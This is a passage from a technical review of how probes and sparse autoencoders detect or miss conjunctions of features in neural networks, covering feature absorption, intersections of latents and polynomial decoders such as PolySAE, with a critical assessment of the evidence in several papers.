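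It is unclear how much of this computation comes from training the layer. When Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout, a similar pattern of readout weights appeared. The two-valued weights lowered the loss only by a constant factor. Much of the success may therefore come from what a readout trained on the right answers can extract from a random layer.

A related dispute concerns a simpler task, in which a network appeared to compute 100 separate ReLU functions with 50 neurons. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the network's advantage to an unintended mixing of inputs in the training target. The advantage vanished when they removed the mixing. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) then used the target without the mixing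 and changed the loss. With the usual squared error, the network handled only half of the features. With the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, it shared its neurons among all 100, using five to seven neurons per feature. Training can thus produce shared computation, depending on the loss. Each of these functions had only one input, so the result does not directly extend to ANDs.

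In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) studied networks that had to learn particular ANDs. They propose that a network computes an AND through a feature channel, a set of neurons to which all the AND's inputs connect with positive weights. Each neuron in the set computes a version of ReLU(a + b − 1) with a learned bias. Channels may overlap, as long as no two share too many neurons.

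The first example from Adler and colleagues was a network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output, which was supposed to be on if any of eight two-input ANDs was true. Among the neurons that raised the output, the two inputs of each AND had nearly identical weights. Inputs 3 and 11, which formed an AND, both had positive weights on the same six neurons, whereas inputs 3 and 4, which belonged to different ANDs, both had positive weights on only two. Other neurons lowered the output when one input of a pair was on without the other. One neuron contributed to four ANDs, even though there were enough neurons for each AND to have its own. Adler and colleagues could still recover the formula from the first-layer weights alone, by matching each input with the one whose absolute weights correlated most strongly with its own. When the network had enough training data, this method almost always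 found every pair.

Adler and colleagues then tested networks with 16, 32 or 64 hidden neurons on between 2 and 64 four-way ANDs of 32 inputs. Half of the training inputs satisfied an AND, and the rest met three of an AND's four conditions. At all three network sizes, training errors began to accumulate once there were as many ANDs as neurons. At that point, the average AND had fewer than two neurons that raised the output and received positive weights from all four inputs. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that these networks did not really achieve superposition. The networks shared neurons between ANDs but did not reliably compute more ANDs than they had neurons.

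### Readable, represented and used

A successful probe may thus reveal very little about the network. Three claims about an AND are distinct: that someone can read it out of the activations, that the network represents it, and that later layers use it. Papers use different terms for these claims. Shi and colleagues, for instance, divide them into six levels and use "representation" only for the weakest, which is that some decoder predicts the feature better than a guess made without the activations.

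An AND is readable if some probe recovers it. A probe that is accurate once a cut-off is applied to its output does not prove that the layer or an earlier one has combined the two features, because the sum a + b also passes that test. The evidence is stronger if the raw output is near one when both features are on and near zero in the other three states, because that requires a nonlinear step. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) also describes the useful check of applying a trained probe, without retraining, to altered inputs whose correct answer is known. For "star and coffee", one could replace "coffee" with "tea" and see whether the output falls. A linear probe's failure is only weak evidence that the AND is absent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites work in which nonlinear probes recovered sentence structure more accurately than linear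 ones.

A network may have no use for an XOR or AND of features that a linear probe can read from it. Marks found that linear probes could read XORs of apparently unrelated features from language models, and gave the example of "is true" XOR "contains the word banana". In the discussion that followed, some suggested that such XORs are by-products, because a network computes one feature slightly differently when another is present. Others suggested that early layers compute many combinations in case one is useful in a later layer.

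A claim that a network has learned to represent an AND therefore requires comparison with an untrained layer. Newgas's frozen layer is one such control. For a language model, one can shuffle the values within each weight matrix and retrain the probe, as Marks did with LLaMA-2-13B. If the readout is equally accurate after shuffling, the probe has found nothing that the network learned. The AND need not have its own neuron, and removing any one of the 25 neurons in the earlier example would barely change the readout. Hänni and colleagues suggest similar caution about the features that SAEs find, since some of them may also be readable without the network using them.

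Later layers use an AND if changing it changes what they compute. A feature that a probe can read may still fail this test. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) examined relations such as the one between a category and its members. In Qwen3 14B, probes often recovered the relation reasonably well, but editing the activation along the probes' directions only weakly affected the words the model predicted.

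A weak effect does not prove that the network ignores the feature, because the probe may have found the wrong direction. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) explains how this can happen. In a finite sample, even a direction the network never uses has a small chance correlation with the target. A probe fitted without a penalty on large weights can exploit such directions, so it may predict the feature well while pointing away from the direction later layers read.

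## What sparse autoencoders show and miss about conjunctions

A probe can only test for a feature that someone has already named. An SAE needs no such target, so in principle it could reveal conjunctions that nobody thought to test. Although an SAE only adds up directions, it does not necessarily miss features that depend on a combination.

### An additive decoder and a thresholded encoder

Take two latents with directions d₁ and d₂, each either off or active at strength 1. The decoder outputs b with neither active, b + d₁ or b + d₂ with one, and b + d₁ + d₂ with both. The four-term number from the definition of an interaction is then

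(b + d₁ + d₂) − (b + d₁) − (b + d₂) + b = 0.

The same cancellation occurs for any two latents at any strengths, and for larger sets too. An SAE's decoder therefore models no interactions between latents, not even pairwise ones, so it is wrong to call an SAE a "pairwise" tool. Modelling interactions would require extra terms in the decoder, such as those in PolySAE.

A sparse autoencoder's decoder sums the contributions of its latents, but each latent can depend nonlinearly on the input features. A latent applies a threshold to a weighted sum, so it can compute an AND of two features, just as an MLP neuron can. The decoder then adds that latent's direction to the reconstruction only when both features are on, so the reconstruction can contain an interaction between them.

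An SAE does not link a latent for a conjunction to the latents for its constituents. Its dictionary is a flat list in which "Starbucks," "star" and "coffee" are separate entries, and nothing marks the first as a combination of the other two. Seeing which latents fire together could help recover the link, but training often removes that evidence.

### The cheapest dictionary for a pair

Suppose the network represents "star" (a), "coffee" (b) and a genuine conjunction of the two:

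h = a·v₁ + b·v₂ + (a AND b)·v₁₂.

Here a and b are 0 or 1, v₁ and v₂ are the directions of the two features, and v₁₂ is a direction that the network adds only when both are on. For simplicity, we assume all three directions are perpendicular and have length 1. An SAE might represent these activations with any of three dictionaries. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the latents' activations, where λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. The table ignores the slight shrinkage of activations that this penalty causes.

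| Dictionary | Directions | Error, both on | Active latents, one feature on | Active latents, both on | Sum of activations, both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | v₁, v₂, v₁₂ | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Merged | v₁, v₂, (v₁ + v₂ + v₁₂)/√3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.73 |
| v₁₂ dropped | v₁, v₂ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The separate dictionary matches the way the network built the activation, but the merged one has a lower loss because it reconstructs every state perfectly with a single active latent. This requires the "star" and "coffee" latents to stay inactive when both features are present. The encoder achieves this by having them read along v₁ − v₁₂ and v₂ − v₁₂, so they detect "star without coffee" and "coffee without star". The pair latent never fires together with either of them, so a search for latents that fire together would find no connection among the three.

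Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves a general version of this result. In an optimal dictionary, no latent is active only when another latent is also active. The v₁₂ latent in the separate dictionary breaks this rule, because it is active only when the "star" latent is. Tilting its direction slightly towards v₁ allows the "star" latent to be a little weaker when both features are on. This lowers the penalty in proportion to the tilt, whereas the longer combined direction adds to the loss only in proportion to the square of the tilt. Training can therefore always improve on the separate dictionary by moving towards a merged one.

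Both dictionaries have a latent for the pair, but an SAE with limited width may not. Let q be the probability that both features are on. Dropping v₁₂ raises the average loss by about q(1 − λ) compared with the separate dictionary. If "star" and "coffee" are independent and each is on for one token in a thousand, q is one in a million. Dropping "star" would raise the loss about a thousand times as much. A spare latent therefore lowers the loss more by representing any other equally strong feature that is on for more than one token in a million. If v₁₂ is only a tenth as long as the other directions, the error from dropping it is a hundred times smaller still.

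More data does not change this ranking. The 8 billion activation vectors that Bricken and colleagues used would contain about 8,000 examples of such a pair, which is enough to learn from, but those examples would still contribute only a millionth of the average loss. Widening the dictionary does not solve the problem either, because a dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs, more than 8,000 per latent, so at most a tiny fraction of pairs can have their own entry.

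### Merged latents without a conjunction

If v₁₂ is zero, the network has no conjunction and only represents two features that sometimes occur together. Two latents with directions v₁ and v₂ reconstruct every state exactly, and their activations sum to 2 when both features are on. If the SAE has a spare latent, it can use it to represent the pair, with direction (v₁ + v₂)/√2. The encoder computes the AND with a threshold and turns off the other two latents when both features are on, which reduces the sum of activations from 2 to 1.41. This latent fires exactly when both features are present, although the network never combined them.

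The saving is about 0.59λq, so it matters most for common pairs. For example, if λ is 0.1 and the pair occurs on one token in a hundred, adding a merged latent lowers the loss more than adding a latent for a new feature of equal strength that occurs on fewer than about one token in 1,500. The SAE then has a latent for a combination that the network does not compute but lacks one for a feature that the network does represent. Dorrell shows that, in the limit of very wide dictionaries, every distinct direction that an activation takes gets its own latent, regardless of how the network produced it.

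An SAE may drop a real conjunction because it is rare, so the lack of a latent that fires on a combination doesn't rule out a conjunction in the network. Finding such a latent doesn't establish one either, because the SAE may have created the combination itself to reduce the number of active latents.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes feature absorption, the best-documented form of merging. It can occur when one feature implies another, as the word "short" implies "starts with S". An SAE can add the "starts with S" direction to its "short" latent and turn off the "starts with S" latent on that word. In the paper's proof, a number δ between 0 and 1 measures how much of the general feature the specific latent has absorbed. Reconstruction is perfect at every δ, but the two activations sum to 2 − δ, so the total falls as absorption increases. The specific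 latent's direction grows longer with δ in this proof. If all directions must have length 1, as in many SAEs, the total is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which still falls from 2 to 1.41 as δ rises from 0 to 1.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model with four perpendicular features and four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When feature 1 could occur only together with feature 0, one latent came to detect "feature 0 and not feature 1", and another latent's direction was the sum of the two features' directions. In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a latent that generally fired on words starting with S did not fire on "short", but a latent for that word did. Ablating the "short" latent strongly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter. After they removed the "starts with S" component from that latent, ablating it had no significant effect. An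 auditor who relied on the general latent would have concluded that the model was not representing the first letter of "short".

Hierarchies of this kind are common in language, and *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves that they allow absorption patterns to be partial minima of the training loss, where training can get stuck. But arguments from the loss do not establish which solutions training reaches. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on synthetic activations with 256 known features in 64 dimensions. In most runs, some features could occur only with a designated partner. No SAE recovered all the features, and none had a latent that met the study's definition of a merged pair. The reconstructions were nearly perfect, but the latents typically pointed well away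 from every true feature, and about 10 to 28 times too many were active. Another 3,300 runs with a standard training method also produced no full recoveries or merges.

Plascencia's setting was harder than the toy model of Chanin and colleagues. It had four times as many features as dimensions, with an average of up to eight active at once, and it used the most basic type of SAE. The criteria were also strict, since a merged latent had to lie within 0.05 of a weighted sum of exactly two feature directions. Dorrell's results for real SAEs are closer to the theory. The SAEs satisfied the optimality conditions on their training data, although this does not prove that their dictionaries are optimal. They increasingly failed the conditions on data further from the training data. This is a concern for audits, because the trigger of a planted backdoor may not resemble anything in the SAE's training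 data.

### Recovering the parts of a merged latent

The decoder direction of a merged latent still contains information about its parts. In the example with a genuine conjunction, the direction (v₁ + v₂ + v₁₂)/√3 has a cosine similarity of 0.58 with both v₁ and v₂ (1 means the directions coincide and 0 means they are perpendicular). Subtracting its components along v₁ and v₂ leaves a third of its squared length. If the features merely co-occur, nothing remains. The remainder could in principle distinguish a direction that the network added for the pair from a combination that the SAE created, but in practice the constituent directions are unknown and the learned ones are imperfect.

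Researchers can look for a latent's parts by training a second, smaller SAE on the decoder directions of the first. *MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) cites earlier work in which such a meta-SAE decomposed an "Einstein" latent into components for "scientist", "German" and "famous person". This suggests which concepts make up the latent's direction, but it does not show that the latent fires only when all three are present, or that the network computes "Einstein" from them.

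Levinson's own method tries to prevent blended latents rather than decompose them afterwards. It trains the two SAEs in alternation and penalises each latent of the main SAE by

exp(−e²/σ²),

where e is the meta-SAE's error in reconstructing the latent's direction and σ sets the scale. The penalty is 1 for a direction that the meta-SAE reconstructs perfectly and close to 0 for one that it cannot reconstruct. Suppose the meta-SAE had learned exactly v₁ and v₂, and σ² were 1, the value in Levinson's preferred configuration. A merged latent for two merely co-occurring features would have a penalty of 1, and a merged latent for the genuine conjunction would have a penalty of 0.72. The method therefore discourages both, though not equally.

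Levinson tested the method on GPT-2 large with 20,480 latents and measured co-occurrence for all roughly 209 million pairs using φ, the correlation between two latents' on/off states. The average size of φ was 7.5 per cent lower than in an ordinary SAE. Automated interpretability scores rose by 7.6 per cent on average, although only 51.6 per cent of matched latents improved. These scores measure how well another model can use a written description of a latent to tell real examples from altered ones. Reconstruction error increased by 9.3 per cent, and the strongest penalty Levinson tried increased co-occurrence instead of reducing it.

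Latents can co-occur less without matching the network's features any better. In the merged dictionary above, the "star" and "coffee" latents never fire together because the SAE has hidden the combination. Levinson's case studies suggest that joint training produces more specific latents. For instance, an ordinary SAE had one latent for "too", while the jointly trained SAE had one for excess ("too hot") and another for addition ("me too"). However, by Levinson's measure, the descriptions of these two latents were less accurate than the description of the single latent (scores of 0.68 and 0.17, against 0.73), and each latent still combines a word with a type of context. The method may help separate unrelated meanings, but the results do not show that it separates conjunctions from their constituents.

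### Intersections of latents

A conjunction without its own latent may still be visible as the set of inputs on which two latents are both active. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out when this is possible for SAEs with ReLU. Each latent is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so the region where several latents are all active is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

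From this they derive conditions for when latents can pick out a concept. The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex region that contains it. One latent can separate a concept from all other data if and only if their convex hulls do not touch. An intersection of finitely many latents can do so under the weaker condition that the concept's convex hull contains no other data point and no limit of such points. An intersection can approximate a concept as closely as desired exactly when the concept coincides with a convex region, apart from differences of zero probability.

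The conditions explain why an AND can require two latents. Suppose "star" and "coffee" vary in strength between 0 and 1 and the network adds no v₁₂. An input with both features at strength 0.4 then lies inside the triangle whose corners are the input with neither feature, the input with only "star" at full strength and the input with only "coffee" at full strength. A single latent that does not fire at any corner cannot fire inside the triangle, so it cannot detect the input with both features at 0.4. Two latents can detect it together if one fires when "star" exceeds 0.2 and the other fires when "coffee" exceeds 0.2. If the network does add v₁₂, one latent reading along that direction is enough. An XOR of two on/off features also needs two latents, for example one that fires when their sum exceeds 0.5 and one that fires when it is below 1.5.

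These theorems assume that the boundaries can be placed freely, but training may not put them where they are needed. Zhang and colleagues therefore examined 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, half ReLU and half Top-K. Top-K SAEs keep only the K strongest latents on each input. They ran the SAEs on 168,964 vocabulary items made up of English letters and scored sets of tokens with F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of selected tokens that are correct with the share of correct tokens that are selected.

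One test used tokens that start with a particular letter and have a leading space, so the definition of each conjunction was known. In four of the five SAEs compared, intersecting a latent for the letter with one for the space gave average F1 scores of 0.53 to 0.71, whereas the best single latent reached 0.31 to 0.47. In the fifth, where 640 latents were active per token, the scores were 0.20 for the intersection and 0.17 for the single latent. So the SAEs often contained usable information about the conjunction without having a dedicated latent for it, but the intersections were far from exact matches.

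Zhang and colleagues also looked for conjunctions that nobody had defined in advance. They selected 120 pairs of latents that fired together at least five or ten times as often as chance, in both the training and the test tokens. For each pair, they showed a language model 30 tokens on which both latents fired and 30 on which they did not, matched for length, frequency and whether they were English words. The model wrote a rule of at most 20 words. In a separate query, they gave it only the rule and had it pick out the matching tokens from a held-out set.

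For 37 of the 120 pairs (31 per cent), the rule described the intersection with an F1 above 0.7. Rules for tokens on which only one of the two latents fired exceeded 0.7 in 1 to 4 per cent of cases. The language model then judged how the 37 intersections related to their latents.

| Judged relation to the two latents | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| True conjunction: their evident shared meaning | 14 | Names of ancient peoples and places, with words for "outdated": words about ancient times |
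| Partial: only some of what they share | 16 | |
| Novel: a clear concept, with nothing in common found between the two latents | 7 | Forms of "add", with verbs of arranging and sorting: verbs such as "add", "insert" and "delete" |

The 14 true conjunctions are about 12 per cent of the pairs tested. The rate among randomly chosen pairs could be much lower, because the tested pairs fired together unusually often. Six intersections had no describable pattern, including one whose latents fired together 18 times as often as chance, so frequent co-firing did not guarantee a meaningful intersection. The classification is less reliable than the held-out test. The language model labelled 38 per cent of the well-described intersections and 37 per cent of the others as capturing what their two latents shared, so this label did not predict whether a rule would work.

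Even the rules that passed may be too broad. The held-out sets contained fixed numbers of tokens from each group rather than their natural proportions, which favours general descriptions. When Zhang and colleagues applied the rules for the 37 intersections to independent tokens, on average 73 per cent of the tokens in an intersection satisfied its rule, but only 41 per cent of the tokens that satisfied the rule were in the intersection. "True conjunction" here refers to the meanings of tokens. It is evidence that features co-occur on a describable set of tokens, but not that the network has a separate feature for the conjunction or that the features jointly affect the output.

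Absorption limits this approach because it prevents latents from firing together on exactly the inputs where their concepts overlap. In one SAE, Zhang and colleagues found a latent for words with an S near the start and another for the letters "st" anywhere in a word. On 306 test tokens that start with S, the "st" latent fired in place of the general one. The "st" latent also fires on words such as "RestController", so it is not simply a more specific version of the general latent. They identified 7,067 latents that fired in place of a more general letter latent. None fired mostly on tokens where the general latent also fired, and about half of the tokens they fired on did not start with the letter. A search limited to latents that fire together would miss many of these overlaps.

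An inactive latent may still have received the input that would normally activate it. In the sparsest Top-K SAEs, which kept 20 latents per token, the general letter latent had a positive score on 85 to 96 per cent of the tokens where only a more specific latent fired, but higher-scoring latents displaced it. The scores before the cut-off can therefore reveal some combinations that are missing from the list of active latents.

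### Latents that switch off in a longer phrase

Combining two concepts can turn off a latent for reasons other than absorption. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested whether adding a compatible adjective to a noun preserves the latents that were active for the noun. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so "yellow shovel" might be expected to activate roughly the latents for "shovel" plus those for "yellow". They placed 200 nouns in the sentence "This is a …", added up to five adjectives before each, and in every case compared the latents active on the noun itself.

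Typically, 20 to 60 per cent of the noun's original latents switched off. The share rose with the number of adjectives and often with depth in the network. The pattern was broadly similar for models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters and for several types of SAE. In a toy model with known features, by contrast, sufficiently wide SAEs kept each feature's latents active when two features occurred together. The instability is therefore avoidable, except in Top-K SAEs, where a new latent can become active only if another switches off.

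Bolik and colleagues traced the missing latents in Gemma 3 270M by applying the same SAE to earlier layers. In the middle layers, about 60 per cent of the missing latents had been active earlier in the network, usually on the noun. Where these latents disappeared, about 80 per cent had scores close to zero on the noun, and only a few had strongly negative ones. The adjective had mostly removed the input that activated them, rather than adding a strong signal against them.

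The cause of these losses is unclear. According to Bolik and colleagues, interference between overlapping directions seems too weak to explain their size and structure. Absorption should be less common in Matryoshka SAEs, which learn general and specific latents in nested groups, but these showed similar losses. Alternatively, the network itself may represent a noun differently after an adjective, in which case the losses would reflect a real change in the network. The experiment varied the text rather than individual features, so it cannot show whether the losses arise in the network or in the SAE.

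This matters for any test that uses prompts to create the four combinations of two features being present or absent. Suppose a latent fires for "shovel" but not for "yellow shovel", "yellow" alone or neither. Its four-term number is then 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1, which counts as an interaction. If adding an ordinary adjective can switch off a fifth or more of a noun's latents, such interactions are too common to be evidence of a special feature for the pair. A latent that fires only for the full phrase is a better candidate, but it could still be a merged latent that the SAE learned because merging makes activations sparser.

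## Autoencoders with terms for pairs and triples of features

An ordinary SAE can add something extra for a pair of features only by giving the pair its own latent, which hides the parts. PolySAE, the autoencoder that Koromilas and colleagues motivate with the "Starbucks" example, offers another way. It keeps the usual encoder, but its decoder also multiplies latents together:

x̂ = b + y₁ + λ₂y₂ + λ₃y₃.

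Here y₁ is the usual weighted sum of directions, y₂ contains products of two latents, y₃ products of three, and λ₂ and λ₃ are learned numbers. If both numbers are zero, PolySAE is an ordinary SAE. Otherwise, the word "Starbucks" can activate just the "star" and "coffee" latents, and their product can add a direction that neither latent has alone.

### One pair's contribution

Giving every pair its own vector would be far too expensive. For GPT-2 Small, a language model with 768 numbers per activation, the vectors for all pairs of 16,384 latents would contain about 100 billion numbers. PolySAE instead gives each latent i a short row of weights, Uᵢ₁, Uᵢ₂ and so on, and computes one sum for each column r:

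aᵣ = Σᵢ zᵢUᵢᵣ.

The quadratic term is y₂ = Σᵣ aᵣ²cᵣ, where each cᵣ is a learned output vector. The cubic term uses aᵣ³ and its own output vectors. These terms use 64 columns for GPT-2 Small and 128 for the other models tested. The linear term uses the same columns and others, for a total of 768 in GPT-2 Small. The products add about 690,000 parameters to an SAE that has 25 million.

Squaring a sum produces the products:

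aᵣ² = Σᵢ zᵢ²Uᵢᵣ² + 2 Σ zᵢzⱼUᵢᵣUⱼᵣ, with the second sum over all pairs.

Features i and j therefore contribute 2λ₂zᵢzⱼ Σᵣ UᵢᵣUⱼᵣcᵣ as a pair through the quadratic term. Suppose U has two columns, and the feature "star" has weights (0.5, 0.2) and activation 2, while "coffee" has weights (0.4, −0.5) and activation 3.

| Active latents | a₁ | a₂ | a₁² | a₂² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
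| "Star" | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| "Coffee" | 1.2 | −1.5 | 1.44 | 2.25 |
| Both | 2.2 | −1.1 | 4.84 | 1.21 |
| Four-term number | | | 2.40 | −1.20 |

With λ₂ = 0.5, the pair adds 1.2c₁ − 0.6c₂ to the reconstruction, on top of what each latent adds alone.

Koromilas and colleagues define a pair's interaction strength Bᵢⱼ as λ₂ times the length of Σᵣ UᵢᵣUⱼᵣcᵣ. In the example, it is 0.11 if c₁ and c₂ are perpendicular and have length 1. Bᵢⱼ depends only on the decoder's weights, so it can be large for two features that never occur together in text. It also omits part of the pair's effect, because the cubic term contains products such as zᵢ²zⱼ, which can be nonzero when only those two latents are active.

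Training also keeps the columns of U perpendicular and of length 1, so no two columns can learn the same combination. The rows, which correspond to the latents, can still overlap.

### What the shared columns do to isolated pairs

A column that has weights only on "star" and "coffee" produces a term for only that pair. With 64 columns, the quadratic term can represent at most 64 isolated pairs if no latent belongs to more than one. To cover more pairs, columns must mix latents from different pairs, which creates unwanted products. For example, a column with equal weights on "star", "coffee", "genetic" and "modified" could represent two conjunctions, but it produces six products, including "star" times "genetic". Other columns can cancel the unwanted products, but doing so barely reduces the training loss when the latents rarely fire together. A large Bᵢⱼ for a rare pair may therefore be a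 side effect of columns that represent other pairs.

Shared columns suit groups of conjunctions in which one latent combines with many others. Two columns are enough to multiply that latent by a weighted sum of the others, as long as all the products point in the same direction. In one example from Koromilas and colleagues, a latent for the suffix "-ers" combines with "administration" in "administrators" and with "photos" in "photographers". Backdoor triggers that join two unrelated conditions belong to no such group, so this decoder is least suited to them, although they may be the conjunctions an auditor most wants to find.

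In GPT-2 Small, using more than 64 columns for the products did not improve reconstruction. Koromilas and colleagues conclude that the extra capacity is unnecessary for capturing interactions there. But rare pairs barely affect the average error, so this result does not rule out that the model has many isolated conjunctions.

PolySAE's decoder can represent interactions between at most three latents. These interactions can involve more than three of the network's features, because a single latent may respond to a combination of features. PolySAE can still merge a pair of features into one latent, and the sparsity limit still favours this because the merged pair uses one of the 64 active latents instead of two.

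### Better latents, similar reconstruction

Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with ordinary SAEs on four language models and three SAE variants (Top-K, Matryoshka and BatchTopK, which applies the limit on active latents across a batch of tokens). The six test tasks included identifying a person's occupation, a text's language and a review's sentiment. For each task, they chose the latent whose average activation differed most between the two classes and fitted a classifier to it. PolySAE's average F1 was 8.3 percentage points higher than that of ordinary SAEs. The difference was 5.5 points when the classifier could use five latents.

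| Model | PolySAE's lead with one latent (points) | With five latents (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 11.7 | 4.1 |
| Pythia-410M | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8.5 | 8.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.3 | 0.3 |

The lead was smallest for Gemma-2-2B, the largest model. With Top-K and five latents, PolySAE scored 77.6 on that model, while the ordinary SAE scored 84.6.

These classifiers take only the latents' activations as input, not the products. The gain is therefore evidence that training with a polynomial decoder makes single latents more informative, but it does not test the interactions. Koromilas and colleagues suggest that the products absorb variation due to context, which leaves the latents more focused. That may be right, but the new parameterisation could also contribute. In GPT-2 Small, the ordinary Top-K SAE scored 67.1. A polynomial decoder scored 76.0 without the limit on columns,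 75.0 with it, and 77.9 when the columns were also kept perpendicular. Testing a decoder with the same perpendicular columns but with λ₂ and λ₃ fixed at zero would show how much of the gain depends on the products.

The reconstruction results provide little evidence that the terms for pairs and triples matter. PolySAE includes the ordinary SAE as a special case, so its error should have been clearly lower if activations contained much structure that only products of features could reconstruct. Its reported error was lower in three of the twelve comparisons, equal in two and higher in seven, mostly by small amounts. Replacing the model's activations with either autoencoder's reconstructions preserved the model's predictions about equally well.

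Probing scores are also weak evidence about a network's features, because partly random SAEs score almost as well as fully trained ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 0.69 for partly random SAEs and 0.72 for trained ones on a similar benchmark. PolySAE's average gain is larger than that gap, so it probably reflects a real change in the latents, but it does not establish that the latents are the right constituents of a conjunction.

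### Co-occurrence and composition

Koromilas and colleagues argue that PolySAE's interactions capture composition because their strengths are almost unrelated to how often the latents fire together (a correlation of 0.06). An ordinary SAE has no interaction weights, so for comparison they used the covariance of its latents' activations, which had a correlation of 0.82 with co-occurrence. But the two correlations are not directly comparable, because the first is for weights and the second is for activations. For rarely active latents, covariance is close to the average of the product zᵢzⱼ, and this product is zero whenever the two do not fire together. Covariance therefore tracks co-occurrence almost by definition, and the covariance of PolySAE's own activations would probably track it too.

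The interaction strength, by contrast, contains no activations. Its correlation with co-occurrence would also be near zero if the decoder weights were random, or if the side effects of shared columns dominated the strengths. But the low correlation does rule out the simple explanation that PolySAE just assigns the largest terms to the most common pairs.

A pair term can improve reconstruction even when the network computes no conjunction. Suppose the network only adds two features, whose directions have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.3, and the encoder projects onto those same directions. Suppose also that when only one feature is on, the sparsity step removes the other latent's false value of 0.3. When both features are on at strength 1, each latent has the value 1.3, so the linear decoder overshoots. A pair term of about −0.18z₁z₂(d₁ + d₂) corrects the error. This correction lies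 entirely in the plane of d₁ and d₂, so a useful check would be to remove the components along dᵢ and dⱼ from each pair's interaction vector and measure how much is left.

Koromilas and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini rate the interactions. Among the 10,000 most active latents, 292,361 pairs had a non-negligible interaction strength, and GPT-4o-mini rated 70,000 of these. They gave the model the tokens that most activated each latent and sentences in which both latents were active, and it rated how well the sentences matched the composite concept that the two latents implied. It gave 8,550 of the rated pairs, or 12 per cent, a score above 0.9.

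This procedure tends to produce high scores even without an interaction, because the sentences were chosen for containing both latents. A latent for "football" and a latent for "conference" will tend to fire together in sentences about football conferences whether or not the decoder has a term for the pair. Koromilas and colleagues report no scores for random pairs, or for pairs with weak interactions but similar co-occurrence, so it is unclear whether 12 per cent is high. Using a different test on ordinary SAEs, Zhang and colleagues found a describable intersection for 31 per cent of pairs that often fired together. The 8,550 pairs are therefore candidates for further testing, although Koromilas and colleagues count them as additional "compositional concepts".

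The hand-picked examples raise similar doubts. In the "Starbucks" sentence, PolySAE's "star" and "coffee" latents were active, while the ordinary SAE's leading latent, after common ones were filtered out, responded to "Apple" and "Google". A latent for well-known companies identifies part of what "Starbucks" means, though Koromilas and colleagues treat this result as a failure to capture the composed meaning. For their three-way examples, such as "-ing", "stock" and "invest" in "Investing.com", they chose the third latent by searching those already active for the one with the largest cubic weight. They did not compare the eight on/off combinations that a test of a three-way interaction requires.

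### Steering without the interaction term

The steering experiment is the only one of these tests that intervenes on the language model. Koromilas and colleagues took 27 concepts from their examples and wrote 12 prompts for each. While GPT-2 Small generated text, they added a multiple of dᵢ + dⱼ to its activations, where dᵢ and dⱼ are the ordinary directions of two latents. The target token rose in the model's ranking of possible next tokens for 230 of the 324 prompts and fell for three. PolySAE's directions worked better than the ordinary SAE's for 21 of the 27 concepts. For example, on a prompt about a cross-border pipeline, adding the directions for "Canada" and "oil" produced "Keystone XL" with PolySAE and "Trans Mountain", another Canadian oil pipeline, with the ordinary SAE.

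The edit contains no interaction vector, although Koromilas and colleagues describe it in their lay summary as steering with the learned combinations. It shows that adding two single-latent directions can push the model towards a compound concept, possibly because later layers combine them. A direct test would add the interaction vector Σᵣ UᵢᵣUⱼᵣcᵣ, with the appropriate sign, and compare its effect with the effects of adding dᵢ + dⱼ, another pair's interaction vector, or a random vector of the same length.

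They also estimated a direction for each concept from 20 sentences that contained it and 20 that did not. The sum dᵢ + dⱼ had an average cosine similarity of 0.37 with this direction for PolySAE and 0.31 for the ordinary SAE, but 14 of the 27 comparisons were ties. This test again used only the single-latent directions. Ma and colleagues point out that work on polynomial SAEs describes representations and their reconstruction, which leaves open how the latents' effects combine in the model's later behaviour.

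### Fitting products to an SAE's errors

Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, also adds products of latents to the decoder. The hypothesis is that networks encode both which concepts are present ("feature identity") and how they combine ("feature integration"). In the first version, Claflin trained an SAE on OpenLLaMA-3B and then trained a second model to predict its reconstruction error from its latents. The second model has a linear part and a factorization machine, which gives each latent i a vector vᵢ of 300 numbers and, in its standard form, computes

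½[(Σᵢ zᵢvᵢ)² − Σᵢ (zᵢvᵢ)²],

where squaring applies to each entry separately. This equals the sum of zᵢzⱼvᵢvⱼ over all pairs. Subtracting the second sum removes the squares of single latents, which PolySAE's quadratic term retains.

The two parts together reduced the validation error by 23.4 per cent, but the linear part accounted for 95.5 per cent of the correction. Most of the gain came from better linear reconstruction, which Claflin notes a much larger SAE might also achieve. In a second version, Claflin trained all the parts together, and the error was 41.3 per cent lower than that of an ordinary SAE. Claflin also measured how much the model's output probabilities shifted when the reconstruction replaced the real activation. The products alone reduced this shift by 8.6 per cent, the linear part alone by 50.9 per cent, and both together by 51.9 per cent, one percentage point more than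 the linear part alone.

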